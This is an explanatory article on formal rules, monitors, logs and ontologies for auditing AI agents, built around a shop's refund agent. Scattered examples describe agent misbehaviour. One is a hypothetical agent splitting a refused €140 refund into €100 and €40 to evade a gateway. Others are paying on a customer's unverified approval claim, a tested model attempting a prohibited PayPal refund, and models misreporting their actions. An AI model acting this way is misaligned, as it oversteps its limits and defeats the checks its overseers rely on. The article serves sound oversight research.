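# Structured task representations and natural-language instructions for auditable AI agents

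## An agent's instructions, plans, rules and logs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database, a payment system or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and run business processes. They mostly direct them with free-text prompts, which describe the task in ordinary prose that the model has to interpret. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have also developed formal languages for describing tasks. These have a fixed grammar and meaning, so a program can determine what a description permits. A structured task representation is a task description written in a fully or partly formal language. Some researchers now want to use these languages for AI agents, because a company or regulator can hardly check whether an agent followed its instructions if nobody can establish what those instructions meant.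 Others doubt that the languages can express what people want from an agent.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message and no further tool calls, sometimes after hundreds of calls. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that this loop was the most common pattern among them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*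 (2025) credits two research papers, ReAct and Toolformer, with making it popular.

On every pass, the model receives one long string of text. The harness labels each part with a role (system, developer, user or assistant) to show how much weight it should carry, but the shop's policy and a customer's complaint still arrive through the same channel. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer traces prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the data an agent reads, to this shared channel.

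Take an online shop that lets an agent handle refunds. The shop gives it six instructions:

1. Verify the customer's identity before opening an order.
2. Refund up to €100 by yourself.
3. For more than €100, get a manager's approval first.
4. Never refund an item twice.
5. Be generous when a parcel was very late.
6. Use your judgement, and tell someone if something seems wrong.

The agent has five tools. *Verify* checks a customer's identity, *look up* opens an order, *ask approval* sends a request to a manager and reports the answer, *refund* returns a given amount of money for an item, and *message* writes to the customer or to a colleague.

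Suppose a customer writes that a €140 coffee machine came five weeks late and leaks. The model requests *verify*, and the harness runs it and appends the result. Once the customer's identity is confirmed, the model requests *look up*, which returns the price and the delivery date. It then requests *ask approval* and, once the refund is approved, requests *refund* for €140 and ends with a message to the customer. The model chose each step based on the instructions and everything that had happened so far, rather than following a programmed sequence.

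Researchers test agents on tasks very similar to this one. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used τ-bench, a benchmark whose retail agent must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else and may send a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

### Four texts around one run

People who argue over whether agents should have "structured" instructions may have any of four texts in mind.

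| Text | In prose | In a formal language |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: what the shop wants done | The six sentences above | A goal and a set of available actions, in a planning language |
| Plan: what the agent intends to do | "I'll check who she is, then open the order" | A workflow file listing the steps and their order |
| Rules: what the agent must not do, whatever it intends | "Never refund an item twice", for a person or a second model to apply | A policy that a program evaluates at each tool call |
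| Log: what the agent did | "I have refunded your coffee machine" | A record of every tool call, with arguments and results |

An agent's instructions, plans, rules and logs can each be prose or formal, independently of the others, and working systems combine the two differently. In Meijer's proposal, the user makes a request in plain English ("Can you fetch and summarize my emails?"), and the model turns it into a formal plan, a workflow file that a program checks before any step runs. In AWS's commercial product *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the rules are formal, but the agent can still work from an ordinary prompt. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each call, compares it with policies written in a language called Cedar, and records the decision.

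Rules can also be written in prose. DynaGuard, one of the systems that Kamath and colleagues tested, uses a second language model to judge the agent's output against written policies. In one test case, an agent supervised by DynaGuard opened an order and disclosed its details to a customer without checking the customer's identity.

An instruction and a rule about the same matter can also differ in scope. Codex includes in its prompt a prose description of its sandbox, the software barrier that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The sandbox is a separate program and confines only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools from outside providers have to supply their own restrictions. An auditor who read only the prompt would know what OpenAI told the model about the sandbox but would still have to find out which actions it blocks.

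For a log, a trace is better evidence than the agent's closing message, because the model wrote that message and may have left things out. Kamath and colleagues define a trace as the list of tool inputs, tool outputs and relevant tool state (such as the contents of the order database) at each step. The running prompt contains much of this, but it makes a poor archive because when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which holds encrypted content that no outside reader can inspect.

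### What gives a language formal meaning

A formal language has a grammar, which defines which strings of symbols belong to the language, and a semantics, which defines what those strings mean. In arithmetic, the grammar rules out "3 + × 4", and the semantics includes the convention that multiplication comes before addition, so "3 + 4 × 2" equals 11 for every reader. English has neither a grammar nor a semantics in this strict sense. People and language models need context and common sense to act on an instruction such as "be generous", so two of them can act on it differently.

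Much of what the software industry calls structured has a strict grammar but hardly any defined meaning. The main example is JSON, the notation that programs use to exchange data and most agents use to request tools. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, the standard for it, states that "JSON itself specifies no behaviour." The grammar allows the same name to occur twice in one object, so a file that gives the refund limit as both 100 and 1,000 is valid JSON, and which limit counts depends on the program that reads the file. Similarly, the order of steps in a list has no meaning unless another specification gives it one.

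Here is how the shop might define its refund tool in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools:

```
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Pays a customer back. Above €100, get approval first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "item":   { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["item", "amount"]
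  }
}
```

A program can use the lower part to reject a refund of "quite a lot", because that isn't a number, but it will accept a refund of €5,000. The one sentence that matters to the shop is in the description field. JSON Schema's *Annotations* explains that descriptions are for documentation and aren't strictly part of validation, so for checking that sentence, the file is no more useful than a free-text prompt.

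The English and formal parts of the same file can contradict each other. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. The model writes a workflow whose description field mentions only those two files, but the argument the computer will use is `*.txt`, which deletes every text file in the folder. A manager who approved the plan by reading its descriptions would not know that it deletes the other files.

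A formal rule may not mean what its author intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its worked example. The English requirement limits refunds to $500 or less, but the Cedar policy permits a refund when `amount < 500`, so it does not allow a refund of exactly $500. The policy is still valid Cedar, and a program would enforce it without fail.

### Always, eventually, before

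The shop could move its limit from the description to the checkable part of the tool definition, as a maximum of 100. That would enforce instruction 2 but make instruction 3 impossible to carry out, because whether a €140 refund is allowed depends on what happened earlier, which a fixed maximum can't check. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 as a tool for reasoning about programs. His version describes runs that never end. Agents stop, so researchers who work on them generally use a variant for finite traces, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi published in 2013.

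A formula is true or false of a trace. It starts from elementary statements that are themselves true or false at each step. For the shop, let `approved` be true at a step where *ask approval* returns a yes, and let `large` be true at a step where the agent refunds more than €100. Three operators then cover most of what the shop needs:

- `G p`, "always": p holds now and at every later step.
- `F p`, "eventually": p holds now or at some later step.
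- `O p`, "once": p holds now or held at some earlier step. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) glosses it as "at least once in the past".

With an arrow for "if … then", instruction 3 becomes:

```
G ( large → O approved )
```

The rule requires that whenever the agent pays a large refund, a manager has already given approval. Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues (2024) give the same "before" relation in another form in *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP*. Here it would be `¬large W approved`, meaning no large refund until an approval. The W stands for "weak until", which allows for the approval never coming, so a run with no approval and no large refund obeys the rule.

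Checking the formula requires no understanding of shops, because any formula of this logic can be converted into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the trace one step at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The automaton for instruction 3 has three states: *no approval yet*, *approved* and *violated*. It starts in *no approval yet*. The manager's approval moves it to *approved*, where it stays. A large refund before approval moves it to *violated*, where it also stays. A program can run the automaton over an old log, or run it alongside a live agent to catch the forbidden call before the money goes out.

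The formula has a hole in it, though. A manager who says yes at nine in the morning has, as far as the automaton is concerned, approved every large refund for the rest of the run. The shop surely wanted a fresh approval each time. Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025), in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, list a stricter pattern, "alternate precedence", that fits:

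```
G ( large → Y ( ¬large S approved ) )
```

`Y` means "at the previous step" and `S` means "since". The second formula requires an approval before each large refund, with no other large refund in between. The trace *approved, large, large* satisfies the first formula and violates the second. Even the second would allow a €900 refund for a laptop after an approval for a €140 coffee machine, because `approved` and `large` do not specify the item. Richer languages can refer to specific items. In the one that Kamath and colleagues designed, a rule can require that the order the agent opens belongs to the customer it has just identified.

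Instruction 4 follows a pattern that Barbaro and colleagues call "at most once". For each item, the formula is `G ( refund → ¬ X F refund )`, where `X` means "at the next step", so a refund can never be followed by another. The formula is sound, but it covers only the trace that the program reads. AWS's rules about past actions, for instance, apply within a single session, so if a customer came back the next day, the rule would not count the earlier refund unless it also checked the order database.

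Instruction 6 can also be written as a formula, `G ( wrong → F told )`, which means that whenever something is wrong, the agent eventually tells someone. The formula is well formed, but no program has a test for `wrong`, so it only moves the vague part of the instruction into a variable name. "Eventually" is also harder to enforce than "before", because a monitor can detect the breach only when the run ends and the agent still hasn't told anyone.

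Few people would have to write such formulas from scratch. In the 1990s, Matthew Dwyer and his colleagues collected over 500 temporal requirements, and more than 90% of them fitted one of a small set of patterns, according to *Events in Linear-Time Properties*. One of those patterns is "precedence", which instructions 1 and 3 follow.

### The languages and the dispute

Temporal logic is mainly a language for rules, while four other families of representation describe the task itself. Task ontologies define the kinds of things a task involves, such as orders, items and refunds, and how they relate. Planning-domain languages, of which PDDL is the standard, describe each action by what must be true before it and what it changes, so a program can search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Hierarchical task networks use fixed recipes to break a large task into smaller ones until only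 executable steps remain. Workflow languages lay out the permitted paths from start to finish, including branches and the points where a person takes over.

Meijer makes about the strongest case for requiring an agent to commit to a formal plan, which a program must prove safe before the agent takes its first step. He argues that logs reveal damage only after the money is gone, and that tests can catch misbehavior but can't rule it out. Experiments with prose rules provide some support for his case. Kamath and colleagues tested two 2025 models with a shop's policies in the prompt and no other safeguard, and measured conformance of 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. In one case, Sonnet tried to refund a credit card payment to a PayPal account because the customer insisted, although the prompt prohibited it. Both models reached 100% conformance when formal rules were checked at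 every call.

However, a proof covers only the formula, and someone has to translate what the shop wants into that formula. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and judged this step to be the bottleneck. On one benchmark, more than 96% of the PDDL that language models wrote from English was grammatical, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it matched the meaning of the English. Writing the formulas by hand takes expertise that most companies do not have. Strict rules may also prevent a lot of useful work. In one study in the review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most such findings as very low, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

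The sceptics' best argument, however, does not depend on benchmark results. The shop relies on instructions 5 and 6 when something unforeseen happens, but they are also the instructions most likely to be left out of a formal version. That version would still pass every check. A manager who reads "be generous" knows that it needs interpreting, but may not realise that a formula with a proof attached does too.

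## What makes an agent auditable

A month after the shop starts using its agent, a bookkeeper finds a €140 refund for a coffee machine and no record of a manager approving it. The customer had complained that the machine came five weeks late and leaked, and had added that a manager, Ana, had already approved the refund by phone. The agent then made four tool calls:

```
verify    customer 5512           → confirmed
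look up   order 880               → coffee machine, €140, 35 days late
refund    coffee machine, €140    → paid
message   customer 5512           → sent
```

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can establish what instructions an agent had, what it did, and whether the two agree. The outsider can check only what was recorded. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that people with the right authority be able to reconstruct and check what an agent decided and did, both during a run and afterwards. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditability from auditing, which is reconstructing events from the evidence, and from accountability, which means someone can judge whether the system complied and assign responsibility. They argue that accountability is impossible without auditability.

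### The auditor's questions

To settle the case of the coffee machine, an auditor has to answer five questions:

1. What instructions did the agent have? The wording in force during that run may differ from today's.
2. What did it see at each step? Here that includes the customer's claim about Ana.
3. What did it do?
4. Did its instructions allow that?
5. Who approved it, and what exactly did that person approve?

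Published definitions cover different parts of this list. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines auditability as being able to trace what each step of a workflow received and did. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the record should link technical decisions to the people who own, approve or waive them. Nian and colleagues come closest to the full list, but they start from a policy that everyone already agrees on, so they don't ask what the instructions were, which is often the hard part with a free-text prompt.

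An audit also depends on whether the record is genuine. Nian and colleagues grade records from 0 to 3 by how well they resist tampering. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the record without relying on the company that produced it.

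A genuine record can still leave the auditor without a verdict. When an auditor applies a rule π to a log L, Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes: *comply*, *violate* and ⊥, which means that the log doesn't contain enough to decide. Each rule needs certain fields. If even one of them is missing from every step that bears on the rule, then

```
π(L) = ⊥
```

however many events the log contains. Take the rule that each large refund needs its own approval for the same item. To apply it, an auditor needs the amount and item of every refund, and the item and answer of every approval request. If the shop logs approvals as a bare "yes", nobody can tell afterwards whether the manager approved a coffee machine or a laptop. This result covers only rules that a machine can check. For "be generous when a parcel was very late", nobody could even list the fields.

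### Verification, validation, enforcement and interpretability

Several other activities sound like auditing, and the coffee machine example shows how they differ. Verification means checking by proof or exhaustive search that a plan, workflow or run satisfies a specification, a statement of what the agent must, may or must not do. A program could verify this run against the formula for instruction 3. It would find the refund with no earlier call to *ask approval* and report a violation.

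Validation means checking that the specification matches what the people responsible wanted. If the shop's owner is happy for managers to approve refunds by phone, the formula is wrong, but a program can't detect that from the formula and the log, so someone has to ask the owner.

Enforcement means blocking or replacing an action before it takes effect. A gateway with the same formula would have blocked the €140 refund, but it would help a later audit only if it also recorded what it blocked. Suppose the gateway refuses the €140 and the agent responds by paying €100 and then €40. A log of successful payments would show two small refunds but not the refusal that prompted them. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes an append-only log that records every decision, including refusals, and the reason for it. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis,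 a gateway that also records refusals, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call while writing signed records, and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

The same rule-checking program can often work both during a run and after it. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) call live checking "monitoring" and the examination of past behaviour "auditing". They point out that an auditor can use any monitor by replaying the log through it.

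Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. It might reveal why the model believed the customer about Ana, but the bookkeeper doesn't need to know that to establish that no approval request went out. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to log a model's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Such logs give an investigator leads, but they are weaker evidence than a tool call. In the logging system described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), the harness writes the audit records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

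### What prose and a complete tool log already answer

To be fair, a comparison should set any formal language against prose instructions backed by good records. For example, a shop could keep its six instructions in prose, save the prompt for every run, and log every tool call with its arguments, result and time.

The auditor can check much of what the agent did because she has the exact wording of its instructions and a record of every action it took through its tools. She can read instruction 3, find a €140 refund with no approval request before it, and know within a minute that the case needs explaining. If the agent had asked for approval, she would also know what the request contained and when the manager answered.

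Many agents' logs fall short even of this. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a temporal-logic monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. With so few of these records, the monitor's general rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

A tool log is least informative about what the agent saw. It records what each tool returned, but the harness may have shortened or rewritten the earlier part of the prompt before the model requests a refund. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, automatic summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. If a colleague told the agent early in a long session to pay nothing more on order 880, a summary could drop that instruction, and the tool log would look the same whether or not it did.

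Shah and Kathrotia built a harness that also records what enters the prompt, what a summary leaves out, what goes into the agent's memory and how often the agent has used each approval. They tested it on 240 simulated runs, half of which had a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the faults and the full records exposed 98.3%, with no false alarms in either case. They chose faults that arise in the places their harness records, so the figures indicate which faults a tool log can miss, but not how common those faults are. The harness's basic checks took well under a millisecond each, and the agent's instructions could stay in prose. Better logging would give the shop most of this gain, so the result doesn't support the case for formal instructions.

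The baseline is also hard to use at high volume. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) note in *LEDGER* that even when every event is visible, a reviewer still has to reconstruct which ones matter for a particular conclusion. A shop with ten thousand refunds a month won't pay someone to do that for each one. It could instead give the prose rules and the log to a language model and ask for violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with a hybrid in which a model only labels each step, for instance as `approved` or `large`, and a program reasons about the order. After each step, the program rewrites the formula to state what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. This serves the same purpose as the automaton for instruction 3. An approval turns `¬large W approved` into *true*, while a large refund without one turns it into *false*, and the program then reports the steps that led to the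 violation.

The logs came from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and ran science experiments in simulated worlds. The hybrid found violations more reliably than models judging alone, and even a small model that only labelled steps did better than the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that the difficulty was keeping track of order. In separate tests on made-up event lists, small models began to fail when two related events were about ten steps apart. Frontier models handled simple patterns at much longer distances but got worse on complicated ones.

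The comparison favours the hybrid in two ways. Alamdari and colleagues assumed the formulas were correct, having written them by hand or compiled them from an existing formal source. They also determined the right answers with their own program and perfect labels, so the hybrid could lose points only through bad labelling. The strongest judges included 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had no tools in the event-list tests, although an auditor's model could presumably write a short script to check the order of events. Prose rules and a good model may well be enough for a refund with four steps. The evidence for formal checking is stronger when runs are long and there are many rules.

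Even a complete log would not settle whether the agent followed instruction 3, "get a manager's approval first", because auditors can agree on every fact and still disagree about what the instruction means. Suppose Ana did take the call and approve the refund. One auditor will argue that the agent complied, because a manager approved the refund before the agent paid it. Another will argue that the agent got no approval, because it relied on a customer's word.

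### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, including the identity of the people who verified a match.

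The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rules on human oversight. Developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand each system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

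Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires instructions or logs to be written in a formal language. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging only tool calls, inputs, outputs and errors does not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. It proposes that logs also record who had authority at each point, when a person checked the work and who owned the final decision. This is one interpretation of a broadly worded article, and it calls for fuller logs rather than formal instructions.

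These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. One reason it gives is that technical standards were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause, since many other duties keep their original dates.

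The shop's agent probably falls outside these rules. The examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include systems that decide on unemployment benefit or score a person's credit, but exclude systems that manage health insurance claims. An agent that used the same software to decide on unemployment benefit would be high-risk.

### Five premises behind the case for structure

The law does not require formal instructions, and auditors can already answer many of their questions from good logs, so the case for formal instructions depends on what they add. That case has five premises, and if any of them is false, an audit question will not be answered correctly.

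| Premise | Question that fails without it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The text has one meaning | What instructions did the agent have? | Auditors agree on the wording and disagree about the instruction |
| A machine can check it | Did the instructions allow it? | A person or a model has to judge each run, and most runs go unjudged |
| It says what its author wanted | Did the instructions allow it? | The check gives a clear verdict on a rule that nobody wanted |
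| People can read it | Who approved it? | The record contains a manager's name, but she didn't know what she was approving |
| The agent keeps to it | What did the agent see and do? | The text describes a run that didn't happen, and only the log is evidence |

By design, a statement in a formal language has one meaning and can be checked mechanically, as long as someone has defined the elementary statements it uses. In the formula for instruction 3, `approved` is true only where *ask approval* returns a yes. Ana's phone call doesn't count, so every auditor who applies the formula will conclude that the agent broke the rule.

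The verdict may still not be the one the shop wanted. Alamdari and colleagues, who favour formal rules, warn of a "Formalism Trap", in which a formal representation fails to capture the social concept it stands for. Approval is such a concept. If managers often settle refunds by phone, the shop would get many reported violations that no manager regards as wrong. A manager who clicks yes without reading would also satisfy the formula every time.

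The last three premises concern people and models, so only empirical evidence can settle whether they hold. They also affect one another. If the shop's managers can't read the formula, they are unlikely to notice that it excludes phone calls, so experiments on readers also matter to the question of meaning. A gateway can enforce the rules at every tool call it controls, but it would enforce a mistaken rule just as strictly.

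### Dijkstra's defence of formal texts

The classic argument for formal texts comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In the late 1970s, he wrote *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* in response to proposals that people should instruct computers in their native languages. Proponents assumed that if the machine did more of the work, its user would have less to do. Dijkstra objected that communication between user and machine is itself work, and that a badly chosen way of communicating can increase the work for both.

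Dijkstra's evidence was the history of mathematics. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that algebra advanced only once Vieta, Descartes and others had given it symbols. Manipulating symbols requires following only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He described the naturalness people see in their own language as the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

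Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in a native language would be as difficult to build as to use. Millions of people now instruct language models without training, which counts against part of his argument. His point about hidden nonsense holds up better. The shop's owner could write "get a manager's approval first" without deciding whether a phone call counts, but to write the formula, someone has to define `approved`. Formalising a rule has this advantage even if no program ever checks it.

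But a formal text can still be wrong, because the rules of a notation exclude only ill-formed statements. The Cedar policy that refused a refund of exactly $500 was well formed. Dijkstra recognized this limit. The same essay describes the computer as a faithful slave, "perfectly capable of carrying out nonsensical instructions", and credits better programming languages with turning many silly mistakes, though not all, into error messages. His argument supports the claims that a formal text has one meaning and that a machine can check it, but gives much less support to the claim that the text means what its author intended.

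Dijkstra was wary of making the notation look like ordinary language to help people read it. In another note, he considered a reader who understands the problem but knows nothing of programming, and has to check a program written in familiar words. He predicted that this reader would probably be satisfied just by recognising the problem. A manager who approved Meijer's file-deleting workflow because of its English descriptions would be making the same mistake.

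## Task ontologies and robotics standards

Someone has to decide what counts as an approval before writing the formula for instruction 3. An ontology records such decisions in a formal, machine-readable account of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. *A Capability and Skill Model for Heterogeneous Autonomous Robots* (Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Fay, 2022) quotes a standard definition of an ontology as a "formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". Sharing is the main benefit in robotics, because machines from different manufacturers need to use terms in the same sense.

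An ontology consists of classes (kinds of things), relations (links between things) and axioms (statements that must hold for them). A task ontology uses these to describe work in terms of goals, tasks, steps and whoever carries them out.

### A small ontology for the refund agent

The shop could start with this:

```
Classes
  Person, Customer, Manager, Item, Refund, LargeRefund, Approval

Relations
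  for           Refund   → Item
  hasApproval   Refund   → Approval
  givenBy       Approval → Person

Axioms
  1. LargeRefund ≡ Refund with an amount over 100
  2. LargeRefund ⊑ has at least one Approval
  3. Approval    ⊑ givenBy Managers only
  4. Customer and Manager have no members in common
```

`≡` means that two descriptions cover exactly the same things, and `⊑` means that everything that fits the description on the left also fits the one on the right. Ontologies are usually written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL). OWL is based on description logic, a family of logics that give up some expressiveness so that a program, called a reasoner, can always work out what follows from a text. Aguado, Gomez and colleagues (2024) name Pellet and HermiT as examples of reasoners in *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy*.

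Suppose the shop loads one record, which describes R1 as a €140 refund for a coffee machine. The reasoner infers from axiom 1 that R1 is a large refund, even though nobody has labelled it as one. It then infers from axiom 2 that R1 has an approval.

When the log contains no approval, the reasoner concludes that one exists but was not recorded, rather than reporting the error an auditor might expect. It does this because OWL works on the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement is unknown rather than false. Instruction 4 has a similar problem. If the shop adds an axiom that each item has at most one refund, and the records contain two refunds, R1 and R2, for the same coffee machine, the reasoner will conclude that R1 and R2 are two names for one refund unless someone has stated that they are different.

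A contradiction arises only when the records conflict with an axiom. Suppose the agent accepts the customer's claim about Ana and records an approval given by customer 5512. Axiom 3 implies that customer 5512 is a manager, the shop's own records list the same person as a customer, and axiom 4 rules out being both, so the reasoner reports that the records are inconsistent. The entry would have passed a JSON schema that required only a name in that field.

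Axiom 4 is a mistake, though, because managers can also be customers. If Ana orders something from the shop, her valid approvals will produce the same error. A better ontology would treat "customer" and "manager" as roles that one person can hold at once, and would forbid people from approving refunds on their own orders.

For finding missing approvals, the shop would do better with Prolog, an older logic language that Aguado and colleagues contrast with OWL. Prolog makes the closed-world assumption, so whatever a program can't derive from its records counts as false. This query asks for every refund over €100 for which the program can find no approval:

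```
?- refund(R), amount(R, A), A > 100, \+ has_approval(R, _).
```

It returns R1. The same definitions and log produce a violation in one language and none in the other, so an auditor has to know which assumption the software makes. The closed-world answer is only as reliable as the log, since an unrecorded phone approval counts as no approval.

### What an ontology leaves open

The shop's ontology doesn't specify that the identity check comes before opening the order. The shop could add a `before` relation to describe the right sequence, but that wouldn't enforce it. A reasoner only draws conclusions from statements, so the shop would need a separate program at the gateway to choose the agent's next tool call or block a bad one.

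An ontology also gives little help when the system changes. *From Ontology Conformance to Admissible Reconfiguration* (Osmani, 2026) examines the Robotic Service Ontology, a public standard for describing what service robots do. When an operator moves a service to a different robot or repairs it after a failure, a reasoner can confirm that the new description is well formed, but not that the new arrangement still meets the commitments of the old one. Osmani proposes an additional layer of rules for such changes. The shop would have the same problem if it replaced its payment tool with one that splits large refunds into instalments. Each instalment would fit the class `Refund`, but none might be large.

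### The IEEE 1872 series

The longest-running effort to standardise a task vocabulary for machines comes from IEEE, a professional body for engineers. IEEE (2015) published the first standard in the series, 1872-2015, in April of that year. It centres on the Core Ontology for Robotics and Automation (CORA), which extends the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) with robots, groups of robots and robotic systems. SUMO, an upper ontology, defines very general terms, such as "object" and "process", for more specialised ontologies to build on. Companion ontologies in the same standard cover robot parts, positions and orientations, and general notions such as design and physical environment.

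CORA's definitions are deliberately loose. CORA requires every robot to be a device and an agent, but gives no sufficient condition for being a robot. A reasoner can therefore use it to reject a wrong classification but not to recognise a robot from a description. Aguado and colleagues add that CORA's language allows only simple classification queries and that CORA doesn't use SUMO's richer logical formulas.

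The next standard, 1872.2-2021, covers autonomous robots. Accuris' *25.040.30*, a catalogue of standards, gives its publication date as May 2022. The standard extends CORA to robots in the air, on the ground, on and under water, and in space. StandICT.eu's *IEEE SA P1872.2 Autonomous Robotics (AuR) Ontology Working Group* describes its aim as a unified way to represent the architecture of such systems. In 2022, Vieira da Silva and colleagues wanted to use the standard for mixed teams of robots. They called it very promising, but found that the ontology was not publicly available, that the printed standard contained only parts of it, and that it was still too abstract to apply.

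The standard closest to an agent's instructions is IEEE 1872.1-2024, on robot task representation. IEEE approved the project in February 2017 and published the standard in June 2024. IEEE (2024) describes it as an ontology for representing, reasoning about and communicating task knowledge that lists essential terms and their attributes, structures, constraints and relationships. It also covers how hierarchical planners, which break large tasks into smaller ones, can represent knowledge at each level.

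The working group had trouble with the word "task" from the start. Balakirsky, Schlenoff and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Robot Task Ontology Standard*, call the term "particularly problematic", because "place part" can mean what the operator wants, the robot's version of it, or the movement that achieves it. They couldn't borrow a definition either. The nearest concept in SUMO, a process with a purpose, requires a cognitive agent, and SUMO counts only biological organisms as cognitive agents. Their draft therefore separates several things that ordinary usage runs together. Applied to the coffee machine, the separation looks like this:

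| Term in the 2017 draft | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The end state that an operator wants | The customer has fair compensation for a late, leaking machine |
| Task | The goal as the robot interprets it | Refund €140 on order 880 |
| Subtask | A smaller task within a task | Verify the customer; open the order; ask for approval |
| Constraint | A limit on how the robot may do the task | Approval comes before any refund over €100 |
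| Capability | Something the robot is able to do | The *refund* tool |
| Behaviour | What the robot does to carry out the task | The four tool calls in the log |

The draft puts goals and tasks in the same branch of the ontology as propositions, which are abstract contents that different documents can express. It puts behaviours in a separate branch for processes in space and time, and a relation links each task to the behaviour that realises it. This distinction helps an auditor, who has to compare what someone asked for with what happened. But the ontology supplies only the link, and whoever fills in the records decides which tool calls realised which task. The draft also doesn't prescribe how to divide a goal, and Balakirsky and colleagues remark that there are as many ways to do so as there are robots and designers. Instruction 5, "be generous", has no obvious place in the table, because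 constraints in the draft are meant to work as functional requirements, such as finishing within ten seconds.

IEEE's *Draft Standard for Robot Task Representation* (2023) aims to provide a standard vocabulary that lets customers combine robots from different suppliers, which could increase competition and lower prices. IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine's *Standards Update* (2024) likewise presents the work as a response to the difficulty of making hardware and software components work together. A shared vocabulary would also help an auditor compare logs from two suppliers, although auditing was not the standard's purpose.

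The working group describes a case in which a shared vocabulary conveyed only some of the requirements. The team behind Eve, a robot that runs drug-discovery experiments, needed new laboratory equipment and sent suppliers a description that used an existing ontology of experimental actions. The suppliers understood that the machine had to transfer tiny volumes of liquid. They misunderstood the requirement that Eve's own software also had to control the machine, because the ontology had no way to specify it, and the device the team selected didn't give the necessary access. Balakirsky and colleagues take this as an argument for a better standard. The case also shows that a formal description can omit a requirement even when everything it covers is clear.

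In September 2025, IEEE approved a project to replace standard 1872-2015, which it lists as inactive because ten years had passed without a revision.

### Who uses these ontologies

The 2015 standard has some documented users. *An ontology-based approach to data exchanges for robot navigation on construction sites* (2021) extends it with building and map data and describes a mobile robot that used the result to navigate a construction site. Balakirsky and colleagues describe an ontology based on the same standard for a robot cell that inserts seals into car-cable plugs with 56 holes. R&D World's *lets talk robots* claims that several universities and companies use or are exploring the standard, but doesn't name any. The standard's table of contents lists mainly axioms and background annexes, and no chapter on testing whether a product conforms.

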